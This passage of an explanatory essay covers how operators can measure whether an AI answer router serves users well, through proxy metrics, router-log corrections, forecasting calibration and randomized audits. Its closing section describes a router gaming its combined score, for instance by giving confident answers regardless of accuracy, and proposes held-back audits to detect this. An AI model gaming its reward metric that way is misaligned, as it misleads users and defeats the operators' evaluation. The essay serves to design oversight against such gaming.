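Here Δ_N and Δ_P are the true effects of a change on the goal and on the proxy. The noise is the variance of the measurement error, which shrinks as the experiment gets larger, so the best proxy depends on the number of users. Suppose return visits have a true correlation of 0.9 with the goal, but their noise is eight times the variance of the true effects. Suppose also that clicks have a correlation of only 0.5, with noise half the variance of the true effects.

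| Size of experiment | Quality of return visits | Quality of clicks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 16 times as many users | 0.73 | 0.49 |

Clicks are a better guide than return visits in the small experiment, but not in the large one. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends this idea to experiments large enough to detect changes in the goal itself, and combines the goal and the proxy with weights that depend on the proxy's quality.

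Across 307 experiments with an industrial recommendation system, the best mixture of three proxies had a quality of 0.302, while the best single proxy had 0.258. Under the paper's assumptions, a quality of 0.302 means that the measured proxy and the true long-term effect have the same sign about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 60% figure includes many changes with tiny effects, where getting the sign wrong does little harm.

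The method assumes that future changes come from the same distribution as past ones, and Tripuraneni and colleagues accept that it may fail where conditions shift a lot. For example, a company might have hundreds of past experiments on how to order its links but none that replaced the links with a summary. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index learned from experiments on notifications could be very misleading for experiments on ranking. One workshop participant said that if activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can deliberately raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, which breaks the predictive relationship.

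### Anchoring value to one trusted signal

Neither of these methods works if the company never observes the outcome it cares about. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, offer an alternative that needs only one behaviour with a known meaning. They applied it to Twitter's tweet-recommendation notifications, which users could dismiss with a "See less often" button. They assumed that nobody presses this button on a notification they value, and used button presses as an anchor to interpret clicks, replies and other behaviour.

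The reasoning is easiest to see in a simplified form. Since only people who don't value a notification press the button, for any behaviour B:

share who don't value it, given B = P(press | B) / P(press | don't value it, B)

Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value. If 0.2% of people who reply also press it, about 10% of replies come from people who don't value the notification.

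The same calculation can fail for clicks. If 3% of people who click also press the button, it gives a share of 150%, which is impossible. The mistake is assuming that people who click press the button no more readily than others. Many click to find out what the notification is about, then dismiss it. If people who click but don't value the notification press the button 9% of the time, the share falls to a third.

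Milli and colleagues had this problem with the real data. When their model ignored the link between clicking and dismissing, the estimated probability of value after a click was 0.32, below the 0.50 they had assumed before seeing any behaviour. With the link included, the estimates were 0.65 after a click and 0.93 after a reply.

These numbers depend on bold guesses. To estimate how people behave when they value a notification, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They checked whether the results looked sensible, for example whether a reply counted for more than a click, but didn't compare them with what users said in surveys. They also explain that "favourite" would be a poor anchor because people sometimes use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

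A search company could use a button marked "this answer is wrong" as its anchor. People who press it have probably received a wrong answer, but people who believe a wrong answer never press it. The model would score them as well served, so it would measure perceived value. Returns marked "not as described" would be a better anchor for shopping, though they come late and cover only purchases.

### What router logs leave out

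A router's log can make a good route look bad because it records only the route the router took. In the invented system with 8,000 lookups and 2,000 comparisons, the ideal router searches only for comparisons, where searching raises the rate of good decisions from 50% to 80%. Its log can't show this improvement because it contains no comparisons that received a direct answer. The log would instead show 80% good decisions after a search and 95% after a direct answer, which wrongly suggests that searching does harm.

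The most reliable remedy is to choose the route at random for a small share of requests. If the operator does this for 5% of the 10,000 requests, split evenly, about 50 comparison requests get a direct answer and 50 get a search. This results in about 15 fewer good decisions, but it lets the operator compare the two routes on the same kind of request.

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, in *Causal LLM Routing*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, try to learn from logs without running a new lottery. They fill in the missing results with a "doubly robust" estimate. For a request x and a route t, it is:

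estimate = r(x, t) + [y − r(x, t)] / p(t | x) if the log took route t, and r(x, t) otherwise

Here y is the recorded outcome, r is a model's prediction of the outcome, and p is the estimated chance that the old router would have picked that route. Suppose the old router searched on 10% of comparison requests, the model predicts 70% success after a search, and the true rate is 80%. A searched request that succeeded gets an estimate of 3.7, one that failed gets −6.3, and each request without a search gets 0.7. The first two values are impossible as success rates, but the average over all requests is 0.80. The average is right if either the predictions or the estimated chances are right.

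They then train the router to minimise regret, which is the utility of the best route minus the utility of the route it picks. Most earlier methods predict quality and cost separately and then combine them, which lets errors build up. On a benchmark of 13 language models, with no penalty for cost, a conventional router that ignored the selection in the logs scored 66.9 and the regret-minimising one scored 85.0. A router trained on every model's answer to every question scored 86.0. A simpler approach that modelled each route's outcome separately scored 83.3, so much of the improvement didn't need the new training method.

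The method requires two conditions. First, the old router must have given every route some chance on every type of request. A router with fixed rules doesn't meet this condition. If it always runs a search when asked about prices, the chance of a direct answer is zero, and the formula would have to divide by zero. Second, the log must include everything that influenced both the router's choice and the outcome. For example, it must include a user's history if the router used it and it also affected the outcome.

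The experiments hardly tested either failure, because the researchers created the logs from complete data. They picked models at random, giving higher probability to those that had answered correctly. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, even the least likely model had about a 3% chance each time. The data also included scored answers, whereas a real log would contain a click or a rating instead.

### Calibrating on questions that resolve

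A router for forecasting questions can eventually check its forecasts against what happened. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, built a router for yes-or-no questions about future events, such as whether an economic statistic will rise. It could base its forecast on how often similar series had risen before, search a fixed set of documents, or take the median forecast from several simulated forecasters. The components were simple programs that imitated language-model agents, and they did not search the live web.

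The router chose a route by applying thresholds to features such as the amount of historical data, the strength of the retrieved evidence and the level of disagreement in it. The initial rule allowed the search route only if evidence strength was at least 0.50 and disagreement was at most 0.35. One version of the router kept the thresholds it had learnt from a 2024 question set, while the other refitted them before each new set, using only questions that had already resolved.

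Wang scored forecasts with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Policy | Average Brier score, 16 question sets from 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Router with refitted thresholds | 0.1839 |
| Historical comparison wherever possible | 0.1841 |
| Search for everything | 0.1848 |
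| Router with fixed thresholds | 0.1867 |
| Best 2024 route for each data source | 0.1940 |

Refitting clearly helped compared with fixed thresholds, but the router's lead over using historical comparisons alone is 0.0002, well within chance. There is also little sign that evidence disagreement contributed much. Wang reports the routes for only one question set, and neither router chose the search route for any of its 1,077 questions. The refitted rule mostly disabled the search route as results came in.

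Picking the route that had worked best for each source in 2024 did much worse in 2025. Recalibrating a router's probabilities on 2024 data also hurt. On one 2025 set, where lower scores are better, a single correction raised the score from 0.1846 to 0.1882, and a separate correction for each source raised it to 0.2004. A perfect choice for every question would have scored 0.1196, but part of the gap is due to hindsight, because the right choice is defined as whichever forecast turned out closest to the outcome.

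If calibration transfers this badly between sets of forecasting questions a year apart, it will probably transfer worse from forecasting to choosing a van. Routes are also easier to compare in forecasting, because whether a statistic rises doesn't depend on which route made the forecast. Wang could therefore score every route on every question. But the route affects what the shopper chooses, and nobody can observe what she would have chosen after the other one. Calibration on resolved questions can still help with the factual parts of her decision, such as load space or next month's fuel price, but not with how she should weigh comfort against running costs.

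### A worked audit

An operator could test its routes directly by grading decisions on requests with known right answers, much as the car experiment did. For example:

1. Collect questions that real users ask and that have a checkable answer, such as which of two vans holds more with the seats folded.
2. Recruit people, give each of them one question, and assign them to a summary or a page of links at random.
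3. Ask each person which van she would choose, and check this against the manufacturers' figures.
4. Record her time, clicks, rating and confidence as well, to see which of these proxies favours the route that led to better decisions.

Recruiting people costs more than surveying users who happen to be searching, but it avoids comparing self-selected groups of respondents from the two routes.

The number of people needed on each route depends on the two success rates, p₁ and p₂:

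n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

| Good decisions on the two routes | Users per route |
| --- | --- |
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
| 80% and 85% | 900 |
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 |

A large company can afford an audit with 900 users per route. If both routes score around 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is still about 3.7 points either way, so a moderately worse route could pass. The operator of a router also needs to compare routes for each type of request, which leaves fewer users in each comparison. If a fifth of the questions are comparisons, each route has only 180 users for them, enough to detect a gap of about ten points.

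The choice of questions can matter more than their number. Suppose again that one request in 20 is a trap like the 4Runner pair and that the routes otherwise do equally well. In a random sample of requests, the overall gap is 2.3 points, and the audit needs about 2,400 users per route. If the operator can identify the traps and test only those, the gap is 46 points and the formula gives about a dozen users per route, although it is only rough for numbers that small. The operator could look for traps among past complaints or questions on which two sources disagree. The operator then has to estimate separately how common traps are, because a sample full of them exaggerates the average harm.

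### Using a proxy as a limit

Between audits, a router still needs daily signals. Designers can set a minimum for an imperfect signal and have the router maximise something else. In the invented system, answering everything directly earns 8,900 approvals, and each search lowers that total by 0.05 on average. With a minimum of 8,700 approvals, the router can't search for everything, but it can search for all 2,000 comparisons and make 9,200 good decisions. Approvals above the minimum don't count towards its objective, so it isn't optimised to increase them further.

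Setting the floor too high reduces the number of good decisions. At 8,850 approvals, the router could run only 1,000 searches, and good decisions would drop to 8,900. If the floor applies to the overall average, quick, popular answers to lookups can offset poor service on comparisons, so separate floors for each type of request are safer. The router still needs an estimate of decision quality to maximise within the limits, and this estimate could come from the audit.

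### Can every combined score be gamed?

A sceptic would say that combining signals only postpones the problem, because a router will learn to raise whichever part of the score is easiest to raise. In the surrogate index above, for example, rephrasing counts against a page, so a router could add three points by cutting rephrasing by 30 percentage points. Confident answers would do that whether or not they were right. A combined score is also limited by whatever it was trained to predict. *Practice and Challenges in Building a Business-oriented Search Engine Quality Metric* (2023) describes a score that combines many kinds of user behaviour to predict how professional annotators rate a results page, so a router that maximised it would be optimising for the annotators' idea of a good page.

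The objection holds for any score the router is trained on, but gaming several signals at once is usually harder than gaming one. An operator can also keep some outcomes out of training. If the router never learns from the audit and the operator writes new questions each time, a rising score with flat audit results suggests that the router has started to exploit the score. Sigerson and colleagues recommend long experiments for a similar reason, and conclude that nothing can replace them for checking a surrogate.

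Even a held-back audit tends to overstate the winner's quality if the operator uses it to choose between many routers, because the regressional variant of Goodhart's law applies to audit scores too. If 50 routers all lead to good decisions 80% of the time and the operator tests each on 900 people, the highest score will be about 83% by chance. The operator should therefore test the winner again on new people.
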